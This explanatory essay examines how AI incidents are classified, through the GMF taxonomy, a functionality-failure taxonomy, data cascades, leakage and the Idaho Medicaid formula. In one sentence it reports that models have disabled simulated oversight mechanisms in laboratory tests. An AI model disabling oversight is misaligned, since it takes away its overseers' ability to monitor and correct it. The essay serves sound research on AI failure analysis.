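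An incident can have several labels from each set. The sets have no hierarchy, and coders can add a label when none fits. Each label has a name of one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words. Pittaras and McGregor wanted general labels, so a coder would enter "Clustering" rather than the name of a particular clustering algorithm.

With open labels, coders don't have to force a new kind of failure into an old category, but a missing label is hard to interpret. If a coder invents "Underfitting" while coding the hundredth incident, its absence from the first 99 may only mean that nobody had thought of the label yet. Pittaras and McGregor planned to organise the labels into a hierarchy later.

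Coders support each label with a snippet of text from a report and, where needed, a written rationale. They also add a confidence modifier, which is "known" if the label almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. A cause with a one-in-three chance of being right should therefore get no label, though an engineer might still want to check it.

### From a mistranslated greeting to a likely cause

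In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in a West Bank settlement posted a photo of himself in front of a bulldozer, with "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. According to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”* (2017), several civilians complained to the Israeli police, who took the post seriously because attackers had used bulldozers before. The police arrested the man before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and released him some hours later.

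Pittaras and McGregor use this case, Incident 72, to demonstrate their workflow:

1. The coder reads the reports and labels the goal. Here it is plainly "Translation".
2. The coder looks up past incidents with the same goal. The search finds Incident 59, in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and Incident 216, in which a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.
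3. The coder gathers expert knowledge about the incident and its precedents, such as how translation models represent text and why they struggle with languages that have little training data.
4. The coder infers the methods. One report mentioned that Facebook had switched to neural machine translation that August, which supports "Neural Network". The coder also enters "Distributional Learning", which roughly means learning what words mean from the words that appear around them.
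5. The coder searches again, this time for past incidents that share the method.
6. The coder infers the failure causes from the reports, the labels already chosen, the causes that coders gave to similar incidents, and expert knowledge. The result is "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

The evidence is weaker for the causes than for the goal or the technology. The software was visibly translating, and its use of a neural network was public knowledge. On the causes, the reports contained only a general remark that Arabic has many dialects and that machines often mistranslate it, which would be true whatever went wrong with this post. In the AI Incident Database's public record, *Incident 72*, a coder comments that the training data "presumably" under-represented the man's dialect. The comment appears in the field that explains the known goal, so a reader who looks only at known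 labels will still come across a guess about the cause.

Other explanations are possible. Quartz quotes the newspaper Haaretz, whose Arabic-speaking sources said that Facebook's transliteration was not a real Arabic word but looked like the verb "to hurt". *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls that description puzzling. If the software confused two similar words, more text in the man's dialect might not have prevented the error. But Google Translate also got the phrase wrong, translating it as "become them". This suggests the phrase was difficult for translation software in general, which gives the coder's guess some support.

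GMF covers only technical causes, so it leaves out the failure closest to the arrest. An officer who read Arabic could have quickly cleared up the mistake.

### What the pilot found

Pittaras and McGregor first tried GMF on 41 incidents, 12.4 per cent of the database at the time. The coders were engineers and researchers with PhD-level expertise in machine learning and AI safety. On average, they gave each incident 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. They marked 48.7 per cent of the labels as known and 51.3 per cent as potential.

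The even split probably makes the causes look more certain than they were. The averages imply about 304 labels (49 goals, 100 methods and 155 causes), of which about 148 were known. If all the goals were known, which is close to what Pittaras and McGregor describe, then only 99 of the other 255 labels (39 per cent) were known. The share of causes that were known was probably lower still, because methods are easier to find out.

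The coders also gave more labels for causes than for anything else, although outsiders know least about causes. Accidents often have several causes, but a coder who cannot decide between two explanations may also enter both as potential. Because GMF has no way to record "one or the other", the record will then look the same as if both had probably contributed.

Coding each incident took 20 to 30 minutes when the coder also had to create labels, and 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed. A coder who finished Incident 72 in five minutes would have less than 12 seconds to read each of its 26 reports, though many of them repeat the same story. The pilot results include no measure of intercoder reliability, so it is unclear whether a second expert would have chosen the same causes.

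### The latest counts

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the most common failure causes at each level of confidence.

| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
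| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

Most of the common potential failures concern data, which outsiders rarely see. The most common known failure, generalisation failure, is closer to a description of behaviour. A system fails to generalise when it does well on its training data but badly on new inputs. A reporter can observe the bad result on a new input but not the good performance in training. Without evidence of that performance, a coder cannot rule out underfitting, in which the system does badly on its training data too. So some of the 68 generalisation failures coded as "known" may be cases where a system made a mistake and the coder felt sure of the usual explanation.

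The counts also lean towards an older kind of AI. The most common known goal is autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, followed by face recognition with 24, while chatbots have 18. The most common known technology is visual object detection, with 74. "Generalization Failure" is a natural label when a car or camera system misidentifies what is in a scene, so that category's lead partly reflects which incidents the coders chose.

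The page does not give the total number of incidents coded with GMF, so readers cannot convert its counts into percentages. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues reported that 188 of more than 750 incidents had been coded, or about a quarter. The database's incident numbers have since passed 1,800, so if nobody had applied GMF to any more incidents, its coverage would have fallen to about a tenth. The database's *MIT* page shows machine-generated codes for 988 incidents.

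It would not be sensible to apply GMF to every incident, though. Paeth and colleagues point out that it does not suit incidents in which AI did harm without any technical failing, such as the malicious use of deepfakes. Such incidents are now common. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, found that 64 of the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 concerned scams, political influence operations or synthetic sexual images. In most of those, the software produced the fake that its user wanted. Incidents that last for years are also difficult to code, because the developer may replace the model along the way and each version may fail for a different reason.

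Even among suitable incidents, gaps in labelling weaken the workflow, because coders can only learn from precedents that somebody has labelled. In Incident 392, a Facebook system allegedly harmed users who spoke East African languages. The AI Incident Database shows only MIT codes for this incident, so a coder who searched GMF labels for other language failures at Facebook would not find it.

### When past labels guide new ones

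Coders can reasonably guess the cause of a single incident from precedents. Counting those guesses is a problem, though, because labels copied from earlier labels are not independent evidence.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the problem clear. Suppose that a coder must choose between two causes, A and B:

odds of A over B after reading the report = odds before reading it × (probability of such a report if A is true ÷ probability of such a report if B is true)

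A news story about a mistranslation would usually read the same whether the training data was too sparse or the model confused two similar words. The fraction in brackets is then about 1, so the odds barely change. The coder learns nothing about the cause from this incident and bases the new label only on the earlier ones.

Suppose six of ten past translation failures have label A and four have label B. Ten more arrive with equally uninformative reports, and each time the coder picks the more common label. A's share rises from 60 to 80 per cent (16 of 20 incidents), but nobody knows any more about translation failures than before. In practice, GMF coders can choose both labels and mark them as potential, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

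This matters most for one of GMF's main purposes, helping developers and auditors discover which failures go with particular methods. In the last step of the workflow, the coder uses the method to infer the cause. If experts believe that neural networks fail on rare dialects because of limited data, they will tend to choose that cause whenever a neural network mistranslates a rare dialect. A table of methods against causes will then appear to confirm their belief. In Incident 72, the precedents may have had a similar influence. The search selected them because they involved translation. Both also concerned prejudiced output, which would lead many experts to suspect biased training text.

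Pittaras and McGregor also planned to show new coders other people's earlier labels for the same incident, to encourage them to consider different points of view. Yet they treat disagreement between coders as a sign that a system is opaque and hard to diagnose. People who can see earlier answers tend to drift towards them, so the plan would hide some of that disagreement. A better plan would be for two coders to work separately and compare their labels afterwards.

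### The value of a marked guess

GMF's main advantage is that researchers can see which labels are guesses. They can leave out all the potential labels, or go further and keep only the causes that a snippet directly supports. This would remove much of the circularity but leave far fewer incidents.

Labels marked as guesses are also easier to correct. Paeth and colleagues describe a process in which experts and editors review labels and upgrade or downgrade them. If Facebook published a post-mortem of the mistranslation, an editor could change "Limited Training Data" from potential to known, or delete it. But companies have a reason to withhold such evidence. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) observes that companies need to catalogue accidents to make better products, but that product liability makes this politically difficult.

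A guess about an incident's cause can be useful even if nobody confirms it. The database has used GMF for Risk Checklists, which finds past incidents that match a planned system's goals, methods or possible failures. The developer of a translation service would benefit from testing rare dialects whether or not they were the problem in Incident 72. Guessed causes only have to be plausible to be useful in a checklist, but they would have to be correct to support a claim that limited data causes most translation failures.

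Nobody has shown how often the "known" labels are right. Researchers could test this by giving coders only the early news stories about accidents that investigators later explained, such as the Tempe crash, and comparing the coders' labels with the investigators' findings. If labels that are supposed to be "almost certainly" right were right seven times in ten, researchers could still use them but would have to treat them differently.

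### Why one incident has four classifications

The AI Incident Database uses GMF alongside other taxonomies without choosing between them. When the database launched its first taxonomy in 2021, McGregor wrote that it offered no "canonical source of truth" and that reasonable people would have good reasons to classify an incident differently. As a result, the record of Incident 72 includes four classification schemes on one page.

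| Scheme | What it classifies | Entry for Incident 72 |
|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | Type of AI failure, among other things | Specification |
| CSETv1 | Harm | Police arrested a man and questioned him for several hours |
| GMF | Goal, method and technical cause | Translation, with a comment on the man's dialect |
| MIT | Entity, intent, timing and type of risk | AI, unintentional, post-deployment; lack of capability or robustness |

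Sidhu and colleagues defend this arrangement. They argue that conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction because legal duties depend on them, but that several taxonomies can coexist if they answer different questions. Separate taxonomies work well for harm and cause, since the arrest and the dialect problem are both worth recording and do not conflict.

Displaying codes from several schemes works less well when two of them classify the same thing. The mistranslation is coded as a specification failure in CSETv0 and as a lack of capability or robustness in the MIT scheme. If the coder's guess about the dialect is right, robustness fits at least as well under CSET's own definitions, because the system received an input it could not handle. The database displays both codes but does not show which is better supported.

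The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) addresses part of this problem through its criteria for new taxonomies. It rules out those that largely duplicate existing ones and requires definitions clear enough to settle disputes. It favors taxonomies whose makers have already applied them to all the relevant incidents and will keep doing so, a standard that would be hard for GMF to meet. Ideally, a new taxonomy should also map onto the other major ones. Until somebody builds such a mapping for the existing taxonomies, a researcher counting specification failures and another counting robustness failures can both include the "good morning" arrest.

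## What if the system could not do the task at all?

A coder who blames limited training data for a bad translation implies that more data would have helped. Most cause codes similarly imply a possible repair, because they describe how a system fell short of something it could have done. But some systems attempt tasks that no repair would make possible, and others never had the abilities their sellers advertised. The taxonomy in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) includes both kinds of failure.

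### The assumption that AI products work

Raji and colleagues argue that critics of AI, like its promoters, tend to assume that deployed systems work. Fairness researchers, for example, often look for the best compromise between a model's accuracy and its equal treatment of groups, which presumes that the model is accurate enough to be useful. Auditors of hiring software usually check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but seldom whether it can identify good employees.

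Assuming that a system can do its task can lead a coder to the wrong cause. Michigan's MiDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. A coder who assumes the system could detect fraud will look for a bias or a badly set threshold, when it may have been unable to tell fraud from honest claims.

Raji and colleagues extend the criticism to AI safety. They argue that worrying about misspecified objectives presumes developers can already make a system carry out any objective they state clearly. They also called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature". That claim now looks weaker than the first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory tests. The report also says that even leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates. Coders now need categories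 both for systems that don't work and for systems that are too capable to supervise easily.

### How the researchers built the categories

Raji and colleagues started from known failures and worked backwards because "functionality" is hard to define. Defining it as fitness for intended use is a problem because some intended uses are impossible. If it means performing as the vendor claimed, a vendor can choose an undemanding specification. If it means meeting people's expectations, almost any ethical complaint becomes a functional failure.

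Their main source was the AIAAIC repository, which then held over 800 cases. They kept a case if someone had claimed that the technology was AI, machine learning or data-driven, and if the reported harm came from a failure of that technology. This left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They divided these up, tagged each with the element that had failed or the cause of the failure, and met between rounds to update, merge and group the tags. Then they chose well-known cases from the media and academic literature to illustrate the result.

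Raji and colleagues produced a set of categories, but they do not report how many of the 283 cases belonged to each type or how often two people chose the same tag, so readers cannot tell whether impossible tasks are common or rare. The 283 cases also cannot be used to estimate how much AI harm comes from broken technology, because the researchers had already removed the cases where the technology was not at fault.

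| Family | Type | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | No plausible connection exists between the data and what the system is supposed to predict |
| | Practically impossible | The target is meaningful, but the developers cannot get data that measure it properly |
| Engineering failures | Design failure | The makers chose inputs, targets or error trade-offs that do not suit the task |
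| | Implementation failure | The makers had a reasonable plan but carried it out badly, for instance with faulty data or too little testing |
| | Missing safety features | The makers could foresee a failure but did not stop it from causing harm |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness issue | The system performs badly in conditions that its development did not cover |
| | Failure under adversarial attack | Somebody deliberately makes the system fail |
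| | Unanticipated interaction | Somebody uses the system in a way its makers had not planned for, without trying to break it |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | A company or researcher makes provably untrue claims about the system |
| | Misrepresented capabilities | A company sells the system for a purpose it knows the system cannot reliably serve |

### Can a face reveal a criminal?

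In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". The Coalition for Critical Technology replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between appearance and criminality is the biased way society defines criminality. Raji and colleagues cite the case as an example of conceptual impossibility.

The objection would stand even if the software scored well on a test. Suppose police stop one ethnic group more often than another, so that its members receive more convictions for the same conduct. Software trained on photographs of convicted people could learn to recognise the group and guess better than chance who has a conviction. Its accuracy would come from patterns in policing, not from any sign of a person's tendency to commit crimes. To apply the code, a coder has to decide whether convictions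 are a fair measure of criminality, which technical evidence about the software cannot settle.

The answer is fairly easy for criminality but harder for emotion recognition. Critics object that its makers use oversimplified categories of emotion and wrongly assume that expressions mean the same thing in every culture. This objection is strong against a product that claims to read anyone's feelings from a photograph, but weaker against a camera that warns a driver who seems drowsy, even if both use similar software. A coder should therefore judge the maker's specific claim, not the whole technology.

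Raji and colleagues acknowledge that arguments that a task is impossible sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds, and that a critic may also need evidence of more ordinary failures. Because of these contested grounds, two careful coders could agree on every fact about a product and still disagree about whether this code applies.

### Impossible for whom, and when?

Raji and colleagues describe impossible tasks as those no AI system could ever do, but they accept that a "practically impossible" task may be impossible for one set of developers and not for another. Their example is IBM's attempt to support cancer treatment in the United States, where health records are fragmented, often wrong and organised around billing. In one project, IBM used invented patients instead of real ones, and the system gave "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In another, the system could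 not reliably extract the timing of treatments from leukaemia records. A hospital system with complete, consistent records might not have had the same problem.

Failing every time doesn't prove that a task is impossible either. New York's transit authority ran a face-recognition pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent, but a bad camera position or a weak model could have caused that.

What matters is whether the model or the data is at fault. For any set of data there is a lowest error rate that even a perfect model could achieve, which statisticians call the Bayes error:

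error rate = lowest error rate possible with the available data + avoidable error of this model

A more capable model reduces only the avoidable error. Developers need more informative data to reduce the error that remains even with the best model. A task is practically impossible if that remaining error is too high for the intended use and developers cannot lower it.

Answering questions about recent events is no longer in this class. No language model working from memory could report the result of an election held after its training ended, because the result was not in its data. Developers then let models search databases and the web, which supplied the missing information. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives this as an example of a task that used to be impossible, though it adds that models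 still did worse on tests that required new information. Outdated answers remain a problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists them as a form of hallucination. If a chatbot names the wrong president today, a coder would probably choose an engineering failure, because the developer could have connected it to a search engine. The coder could reasonably have chosen "practically impossible" for the same answer from an early chatbot.

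Predictive policing has not changed in the same way. Raji and colleagues argue that accurate data on when and where crimes occur does not exist and never will, since victims do not report every crime and police find more crime where they look for it. Suppose that two districts each have 100 burglaries in a year, and that residents report 80 in the first and 40 in the second. A model that predicts the reports perfectly will rate the first district as twice as dangerous, and it will get a perfect score when tested against police records. A stronger model would only reproduce the error more exactly. The claim that accurate data will never exist probably does not hold for every offence, though. Owners report most stolen cars because their insurers require it, so the code is less suitable for a tool that predicts car theft than for one that predicts drug dealing.

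For long tasks, the model is more often the obstacle, and the code can quickly become outdated. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that AI agents could not yet plan and book travel, because they fail more often as tasks get longer. It also reported that the length of task they can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, agents could handle tasks four times as long in 14 months. Anyone who coded travel booking as impossible in February should check whether the code is still correct.

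A code that expires makes it harder to compare incidents over time. Sidhu and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a taxonomy based on pre-transformer technology, which would now put most incidents under "other". Constant revision would keep the categories meaningful but prevent comparison with earlier years. For impossible tasks, a reasonable compromise is to judge each incident by what developers could do at the time, and to record the date and why the task was judged impossible. A later reader could then see whether the obstacle was missing data or a weak model.

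### When the task was possible

The other three families cover systems that could have worked, or that worked less well than their makers claimed. The cases Raji and colleagues chose often fit more than one type.

After the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed organised cheating in English tests for UK visas in 2014, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken tests for others. It classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39 per cent as "questionable". The Home Office could not validate these results itself and did not at first ask an expert to do so, but it began cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" tests. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. If those rates apply to the roughly 33,900 invalid results, between about 340 and 10,200 were wrong. Some 12,500 people appealed against immigration decisions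 and 3,600 won, though only a fraction of those won by disproving the allegation.

Raji and colleagues code this as a design failure because the system put far more weight on catching cheats than on protecting innocent people, but they admit they cannot be sure its makers tuned it that way. Their scheme has no confidence modifier, so the code does not show this doubt. "Missing safety features" would also fit, because they apply that code to government systems without a working appeals process. They put Idaho's formula for Medicaid benefits under both implementation failure and missing safety features, but give no general rule for when a case should have two codes.

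Their example of a robustness issue is a Google search for what to do during a seizure. The language model could not handle negation and returned advice on what not to do. Negation is common in search, so a coder could equally blame inadequate testing before release. The family names add to this confusion because "engineering" refers to the work in which the fault arose, while "post-deployment" refers to when people noticed it, and one fault can fit both.

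Communication failures are the taxonomy's most useful addition to the technical schemes. The start-up ScaleFactor attracted investors by claiming that its AI could replace accountants for small businesses. According to former employees, dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again. GMF's technical failure causes would help little here, because the main problem was a false claim about who did the work.

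Misrepresentation is harder to establish, because the coder must know what the seller knew. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition product, at its default setting, to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots. The product falsely matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence of 95 or 99 per cent, but its marketing had used 80 or 85 per cent, and at least one police client said it had not known it needed to change the default. Raji and colleagues conclude that Amazon misrepresented the product. Without that marketing history, a coder might have blamed the police for using the wrong setting.

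The choice of family also affects the remedy. Engineers can repair a design failure, but the only sensible response to an impossible task is to stop attempting it. Raji and colleagues suggest that US regulators could treat selling a system for an impossible task as a deceptive practice, and that product liability law is better suited to engineering failures, because the maker could have built a working version.

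### From functionality to reliability

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Raji helped write, reproduced the whole taxonomy in May 2024. Its official version misprints the first type as "Conceptually Possible", so the original paper is a safer source for the categories. The report also changes the meaning of the first family by describing an impossible task as one beyond the capability of the system in use. Under that definition, a task can be impossible for a cheap model even if an expensive one released the same day does it easily.

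A later edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), replaced the table with three reliability issues: hallucinations, failures of common-sense reasoning and failures of contextual knowledge. It still cited Raji and colleagues for the point that misconceptions about AI lead people to use it for impossible tasks. The 2026 edition has five categories, including failures of tool use and of coordination between agents, but none for impossible tasks.

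These newer categories are easier to apply but contain less information about causes. After GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, some lawyers began using it at work, and courts penalised lawyers who submitted its errors. "Hallucination" describes the invented citations in such a case but leaves out the exam result that led people to trust the model. A coder using the older taxonomy could record that result as a communication failure.

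The taxonomy has had more influence on researchers who code incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) used it as the starting point for a codebook on generative AI and added failures in how people use the systems.

### Tempe as a missing safeguard

Raji and colleagues code the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash as "missing safety features", but part of their reasoning is mistaken. They write that the NTSB cited inadequate safety measures as the probable cause, but in the Tempe case the NTSB listed them only as contributing factors. They also mention the car's inability to detect the pedestrian, although its sensors did detect her.

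The code is still good because other NTSB findings support it. Uber expected its experimental system to fail at times, so safe testing depended on having something to catch those failures. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks it anticipated from the system's limitations, and that it had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's safety systems without fully replacing them. This is very close to the definition of a missing safety feature.

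"Design failure" also fits, because Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for jaywalkers. A coder should enter both codes if the codebook allows it, since "design failure" describes why the software failed and the other code describes why nothing made up for the failure. The task was not impossible, because the car's standard safety equipment avoided hitting the woman in most of Volvo's simulations.

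## When does a failure count as a data problem?

Raji and colleagues coded Idaho's formula for Medicaid benefits as both an implementation failure and a case of missing safety features. Yet the state had thrown out most of its records before it built the formula, and many coders would call that a data problem. To choose between these codes, a coder needs to know what can go wrong with data and how far back from the harm to trace a failure.

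### How faults in data build up

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "data cascades" for "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". Over time, cascades result in technical debt, the extra work that developers create for later by taking shortcuts. A cascade typically begins before anyone builds the model and becomes apparent late in development or after release.

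The researchers, who worked at Google, interviewed 53 people building AI for purposes such as diagnosing cancer, assessing loans and protecting wildlife. Twenty-three of the interviewees worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. Ninety-two per cent of the interviewees had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in the same project.

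| Type of cascade | Share of practitioners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brittle contact with the physical world | 54.7% | Weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Too little expertise in the field of use | 43.4% | Engineers predict poaching from records that omit most attacks |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Field staff forget to reset a GPS app, which records a position every hour instead of every five minutes |
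| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% | Collaborators change a data format without understanding its context, and a robotics team loses four months of data |

These are shares of people who described a cascade, so they do not measure how often AI projects fail because of data. The interviewers asked specifically about data and found some participants through personal contacts. The interviewers also did not measure intercoder reliability when they sorted the answers.

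The poaching example shows how a cascade develops. A team in India trained a model to predict where poachers would strike, using records that left out most of the attacks. After the team deployed the model, patrollers objected that its predicted locations were wrong. The team learned about the missing attacks only by working with the patrollers. The patrols were already short of resources, so following the model could have concentrated them in a few areas and driven the poachers to others.

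As with predictive policing, an ordinary test would probably not have exposed the gap, because the records held back for testing would have lacked the same attacks. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that developers have standard measures, such as accuracy, of how well a model fits its data, but none of how well the data fit the world. Cascades involving the physical world took longest to appear, sometimes two or three years. Developers had trained their models on clean data, and problems began when lenses got dusty or sensors shifted.

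### Six faults to keep apart

"Bad data" covers at least six different faults, and each calls for a different repair.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative sample | The records leave out or under-represent cases that the system will meet | A model learns from one hospital's scans and then serves many hospitals |
| Wrong labels | The records give the model wrong answers to learn from | A model learns from an insurer's mistaken decisions on claims |
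| Poor proxy | The records measure something other than the intended target | A formula uses past spending to estimate how much care people need |
| Leakage | Training or testing uses information that would not be available in real use | A model predicts high blood pressure from the drugs that patients take for it |
| Drift | The data matched the world at first, but the world or the equipment changed | A model from the first day of a pandemic is still in use on day 100 |
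| Collection without consent | Developers used people's data without their informed agreement | A company trains a chatbot on posts that it copied from the web |

Wrong labels and poor proxies are easy to confuse because a model trained on either learns the wrong thing. Checking the records against the original files can expose a wrong label, but a poor proxy will pass that check because the record is accurate. One practitioner who worked with insurance claims told Sambasivan and colleagues that 10 to 15 per cent of past decisions were wrong, but also that two people could differ over whether to accept a claim. Where assessors can reasonably disagree, a past decision is better described as a proxy for whether the claim was valid than as a wrong label.

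To distinguish drift from an unrepresentative sample, a coder has to know when the developers collected the data and when conditions changed. News reports seldom give either date. Even with both dates, coding a failure as drift can obscure a more ordinary cause. Another practitioner described errors that appeared when an eye-scanning device wasn't properly serviced every 12 months. Its images did drift from the training data, but the way to fix the problem was to service the device.

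Collection without consent differs from the other five because the system may work perfectly. Cleaner data would not help someone whose photographs a company took without asking. A codebook that covers only data faults that cause malfunctions will miss this one. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey about 14 ways generative AI can fail, lists problematic collection separately from data quality. But its data-quality category combines biased, unbalanced and dirty data, so a coder who used it could not record which of these caused a failure.

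### Leakage and misleading test scores

Leakage can make a weak model look good. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 patients in a test set also appeared in the training data, and that the model gets all of these right because it has memorised them. If it is right about 70 per cent of new patients, its score will be

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%

The developers will expect the model to be right 82 per cent of the time, but in a clinic that sees only new patients the figure will be 70 per cent.

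*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. It distinguishes eight types in three groups. Researchers may fail to keep test data separate from training data, as in the example above. They may give the model inputs it should not have, such as the blood-pressure drugs. Or they may test it on data that does not represent the population their claim is about.

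In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 scientific fields. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* gives the latest count, 648 papers in 30 fields as of May 2024. One review of legal research examined 171 papers and contributed 156 of the 648, almost a quarter. The count rose because the list now includes more reviews, so the increase does not show that leakage has become more common. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their survey a lower bound because fields use different names for the same errors and most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

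Such errors can go unnoticed for years in prominent work. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 gathered over 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. In another, the inputs included proxies for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not substantively outperform logistic regression.

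Nobody could have found the errors in the civil war papers by reading them, according to Princeton University's page. Companies usually publish much less about their products than scientists do about their methods, so a coder with only a news story has almost no chance of detecting leakage.

Leakage is also likely to be a contributing factor rather than the proximate cause. If a hospital buys a diagnostic model because leakage inflated its score, reporters will see the missed diagnoses, and a coder will probably record a generalisation failure. Leakage would explain why the developers did not expect the missed diagnoses.

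Leakage also overlaps with unrepresentative samples. Kapoor and Narayanan count an unrepresentative test set as leakage, although earlier researchers did not. They cite pneumonia models that learned from one hospital's images and failed on another's. The narrow training data explain the errors, and testing on the same hospital's images would explain why nobody anticipated them. A codebook needs to specify whether "leakage" refers to the training problem or the testing problem, or coders will use the word for both.

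### Was Idaho's formula a data failure?

Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare used a spreadsheet to set a yearly limit on Medicaid spending for adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community. An assessor entered each person's needs, and a formula adjusted a fixed starting sum. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation. After the department revised the formula in 2011, some people's limits fell by more than 30 per cent.

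The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the data behind the formula in unusual detail.

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Participant records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| After removal of plainly erroneous records | About 2,212 |
| After removal of records whose Medicaid numbers matched nothing in the department's systems | About 1,569 |
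| After removal of other incomplete or unbelievable records, including one with a budget of $24 million | 998 |
| Records that the statistical software could use | 733 |

By the court's numbers, the department used only 733 of 3,512 records, or 21 per cent, and lost the other 79 per cent. People usually describe the loss as two-thirds. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, used that figure in an interview with Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, which Raji and colleagues quote, and the court put the unused share of the original sample at 66 per cent. The two-thirds figure is correct only as a share of the records that remained after the first removal.

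Discarding faulty records is good practice, so the number discarded does not determine whether the failure counts as a data problem. The department argued that its final sample of 733 records was still statistically significant. If those records had been accurate and representative, the formula might have been sound.

The records were not representative. The department's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell had substantially fewer records than its size warranted, probably because record-keeping there had changed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found. These findings are good evidence for coding the failure as a data problem.

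Raji and colleagues classified the case as an implementation failure because validating data is a critical step in building a system, and the team went ahead with a highly problematic dataset. The court's findings support this classification. The department did not investigate at the time why its software had rejected 265 of the last 998 records. It knew the formula needed recalculating every year but did not recalculate it, and it never checked how many people received too little. Its programme manager testified that lawyers had advised against testing during the litigation, which may excuse some of the later neglect but not the lack of checks beforehand. By the department's own estimates, the formula gave as many as 10 or 15 per cent of participants inadequate budgets. When staff reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62 per cent of them.

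The choice between the codes depends on whether the makers could have found the fault with reasonable checks, and whether better records alone would have prevented the harm. Idaho could have found the regional gap by comparing each region's share of the sample with its share of participants. Eppink told Stanley that the plaintiffs' experts had also found basic statistical flaws in the formula's structure, so better records might not have been enough. The formula also relied on past spending, so it could have underestimated the needs of someone who had previously gone without care. Implementation failure is therefore the better single code. A data code would be better if the department had checked its records properly and still missed an error inherited from, say, hospital billing files.

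Other codebooks classify data problems differently. Raji and colleagues have no family for data and count a lack of suitable data under impossible tasks, while *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* puts poor training data under design. To count data problems across these schemes, a researcher would do better to use two fields, one for the faulty part and one for the neglected work. The Idaho case would then have "unrepresentative sample" in the first field and "no validation" in the second.

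### Why news reports miss data faults

The plaintiffs in Idaho needed a court order to see the formula, which the state had called a trade secret. Eppink told a US Senate committee that they then spent months taking evidence and paid three experts over $40,000 to work out what was wrong with it (*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, 2023). A coder who read about the cuts in 2012 would have known little more than that budgets had fallen.

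Many data faults never become incidents. Some of the cascades that Sambasivan and colleagues documented ended when a team abandoned its project or discarded a dataset, losses that are not newsworthy. Other faults cause harm too gradually for anyone to report. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. In their scenario, no individual can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

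Geography probably makes the undercount worse. Conflicting rewards caused cascades for 8 of the 14 practitioners in the African countries but only 2 of the 16 in the United States, where developers could more often use existing data instead of asking busy nurses or farmers to collect it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports that the three main incident repositories rely mostly on English-language sources.

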